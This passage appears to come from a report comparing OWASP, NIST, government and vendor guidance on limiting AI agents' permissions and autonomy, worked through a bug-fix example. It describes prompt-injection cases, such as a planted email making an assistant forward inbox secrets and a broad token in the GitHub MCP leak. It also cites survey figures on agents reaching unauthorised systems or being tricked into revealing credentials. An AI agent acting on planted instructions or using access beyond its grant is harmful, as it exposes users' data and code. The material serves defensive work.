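OWASP, an open community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, treats the same problem as a vulnerability. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever caused that output. OWASP attributes these actions to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy.

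OWASP illustrates these with an assistant that summarises a user's email. A planted message gets it to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds. The table lists OWASP's remedies alongside the corresponding weaknesses in the 2025 GitHub leak.

| Excess | OWASP's remedy for the email assistant | Weakness in the GitHub leak |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Use a tool that can only read mail | An agent asked to look at issues could also open pull requests |
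| Permissions | Connect with a read-only OAuth scope | The token also covered private repositories |
| Autonomy | Have the user review each message and press send | "Always Allow" let calls run without confirmation |

Any one of these remedies could stop the theft of email, but a read-only tool depends on its author having written it correctly, and the review depends on the user's attention. The mail service enforces the read-only scope, so the scope still works if the tool has a bug. For an assistant that never needs to send mail, the read-only scope is the best place to start.

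OWASP also advises developers to avoid open-ended tools such as a general shell, and to have the services behind the tools authorise each action instead of relying on the model to do so. It recommends logging and rate limits too, but only as ways to reduce damage.

OWASP differs from the government agencies on identity. It asks that an action on a user's behalf run in that user's context, with the minimum privileges necessary. For an agent that reads a user's code repository, the user should sign in through OAuth and grant the smallest scope that works. A token that identifies both the user and the agent can satisfy both OWASP and the agencies.

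In September 2026, OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its list of the top 10 security risks for applications built on language models, after comparing the list with thousands of real incidents. Excessive agency moved from sixth place to third. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said expert opinion and the incident record agreed most clearly on this risk. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP, adds that developers shouldn't store credentials in a model's hidden instructions or use those instructions as the only control on what the model may do.

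### OWASP's separate list for agents

In December 2025, OWASP (2025) published a list of the top ten risks for agentic applications, two of which directly concern permissions. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes one of them, tool misuse, as agents misusing legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excess privilege or poisoned input. The other, identity and privilege abuse, covers agents that reuse, escalate or leak inherited credentials.

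This list divides the problem more finely than the excessive agency entry does, but real cases don't always fit one category. OWASP gives the GitHub MCP leak as an example of a supply chain vulnerability, which is odd because the leak came from a broad token, not flawed server code. An organisation that only checked where its MCP servers came from would have missed the cause.

The security vendor Aikido writes in *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* that the list also introduces "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Least privilege limits what an agent can reach, while least agency also limits how much it does before a person or another control steps in. Neither principle specifies how much access or autonomy a given agent should have. OWASP has since accepted a donated Agent Control Standard, which it expects will extend its advice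 towards enforcement while agents run.

### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In January, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued a *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (NIST, 2026). In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible project on applying identity standards to agents. NIST (2026) invited comments on the paper, and Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses.

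NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the February paper used "AI". NIST has released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. It has not yet produced a draft project description and still describes the project as potential, although Galluzzo describes it as planned. So NIST has no finished standard for agent identity for organisations to adopt.

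*Back to the Future*, a staff post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, is the clearest statement of NIST's thinking so far. They argue that companies are repeating old mistakes with agents, such as sharing people's credentials, using long-lived keys and granting broad access. They say agents should have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates them. This approach resolves most of the difference between OWASP's guidance and that of the government agencies.

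Fisher and Galluzzo also identify standards that could help:

- **Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession** ties a token to a key, so a thief can't use a copied token alone.
- **Rich Authorization Requests** let an application ask for more specific permissions than an ordinary OAuth scope can express.
- **Transaction Tokens** are a way of carrying the details of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents, so that it can narrow at each step.

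Fisher and Galluzzo are more cautious about human approval than the agencies are. They compare approving requests by reflex to giving in to an attacker who sends repeated login notifications. They suggest "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of intended actions together, as one possible solution. They also warn that an agent may use a request for input to obtain a user's password.

The post recommends a hardened environment or a sandbox for agents that run on a developer's own computer under the developer's account. Fisher and Galluzzo expect agents to find stray credentials or exploit vulnerabilities even under strict limits, so they also want organisations to manage credentials properly everywhere else.

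### Vendor advice and vendor defaults

Vendors can do more than governments or OWASP because they can build limits into their products. The table separates these built-in limits from the choices vendors leave to customers.

| Product | Left to the customer | Built in or on by default |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP server | The token's scope, read-only mode and lockdown mode | The hosted server blocks recognisable secrets on their way to public repositories |
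| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Any extra token and the repositories it covers | Read-only access for the agent, with proposed changes held for checks |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Removing stray credentials, writing deny and ask rules, isolating the agent | Protected settings files, and a classifier that reviews many actions |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex | Which repositories to connect, and whether Codex runs with full access | ChatGPT's GitHub app can only read |
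| Google's Gemini CLI action for GitHub | Who can start a run | No built-in check on who starts a run |

GitHub's principles for Agentic Workflows are the most restrictive of these because they start from the assumption that the agent will misuse whatever it can reach. GitHub's MCP server relies much more on the customer's choice of token. Anthropic also leaves customers to arrange human review of high-stakes changes to production.

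Google's advice is closer to OWASP's. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* advises Android app developers to limit the tools and Android permissions the model can use, give each tool a narrow function, and require human approval for every high-impact operation. The app's developer has to implement all of these measures.

Wang and colleagues counted exploitable workflows and found the lowest shares among actions with a built-in check on who could start a run. This suggests that defaults matter more than advice, because an unsafe setup is easier to create when the safe one takes extra work.

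Customers can't rely completely on default limits, because vendors change them, as Anthropic did with auto mode's limit on pushes. A customer who needs a particular limit should set it explicitly, preferably at the service that holds the data.

### One bug fix under each set of advice

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a rounding error in the private `web-shop` repository and update the bug's ticket, which is in another company's tracking system. The agent has to read the ticket and the code, edit files, run tests, open a pull request and update the ticket.

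| Guidance | What it recommends for this request | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Joint government guidance | A registered identity, access to this repository and ticket only, credentials that end with the job, approval of high-impact steps | Whether changing shop code is low-risk, and which steps are high-impact |
| OWASP's excessive agency entry | Narrow tools, the developer's own access with minimum scopes, checks at both services | How to run tests without an open-ended tool |
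| NIST staff post | An agent identity tied to the developer, short-lived tokens for each service, a sandbox if the agent runs locally | Which standards to use, and how many approvals are too many |
| GitHub | A token for this project only | The token's exact permissions |
| Anthropic | No stray credentials nearby, explicit rules for anything the agent must never do | Which actions need such a rule |
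| OpenAI | Only the necessary repository connected | How much Codex may do without review |
| Google's Android advice | The fewest tools possible, approval of high-impact operations | Which operations count |

A reasonable choice for the repository is a GitHub App installed only on `web-shop`, with write access to Contents and Pull requests but not Workflows. The agent would use a user access token, which ties its actions to the developer, as the NIST post recommends. The application should revoke the token when the job ends and keep the refresh token away from the agent.

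With that token, any approval the repository requires must come from a colleague. That puts human review at the merge, where a mistake starts to affect customers. Also prompting for every file edit would probably make the reviews worse.

The guidance is harder to apply to running the tests. The developer could replace the shell with a tool that runs only the test command, as OWASP suggests, but the tests execute code the agent has just edited, so the tool still needs a sandbox. Pushing the branch may also start build jobs that have network access and secrets. The agencies list outgoing network traffic among the actions that may need approval, so the operator should either remove the secrets from those jobs or have a person approve the push.

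The agent needs a separate credential for the ticket, and the tracking system may not be able to limit that credential to one ticket. In that case, a policy check can restrict the agent to that ticket number and to the fields it may change. If customers can write in the ticket and read the replies, an agent with access to private code has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta and could leak the code.

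The agencies recommend data loss prevention controls for agents but don't specify what those controls should block here. One solution is to let the agent set the ticket's status and link the pull request, but not write any text. The customer would get a less helpful reply, but someone on the team could add an explanation after reviewing the fix.

### Whether organisations follow the advice

The available evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from companies that sell security products. SailPoint, which sells identity software, commissioned a 2025 survey from Dimensional Research. According to *What is excessive agency?*, by the vendor Identra, 80% of companies in the survey reported that their agents had taken unintended actions. The survey also found that 39% of organisations reported agents accessing unauthorised systems, and 23% reported that someone had tricked an agent into revealing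 credentials.

These figures count incidents rather than measure compliance, and an unintended action may be harmless. The figures on unauthorised access and revealed credentials are more informative, because an agent can enter an unauthorised system only if nothing blocks it and can reveal a credential only if it has access to one. Those two figures suggest that many organisations had given agents more access than they intended, though SailPoint has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

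The survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata comes closer to measuring compliance. An organisation that follows the agencies' advice on identity and logging should be able to trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor, and most of those surveyed couldn't do so everywhere. Strata also sells identity software, so it has a commercial interest in that finding. Astrix's count of open-source MCP servers that rely on long-lived secrets dates from October 2025, before the joint guidance, so it could serve as a baseline for a later count but can't show whether the advice has changed anything.
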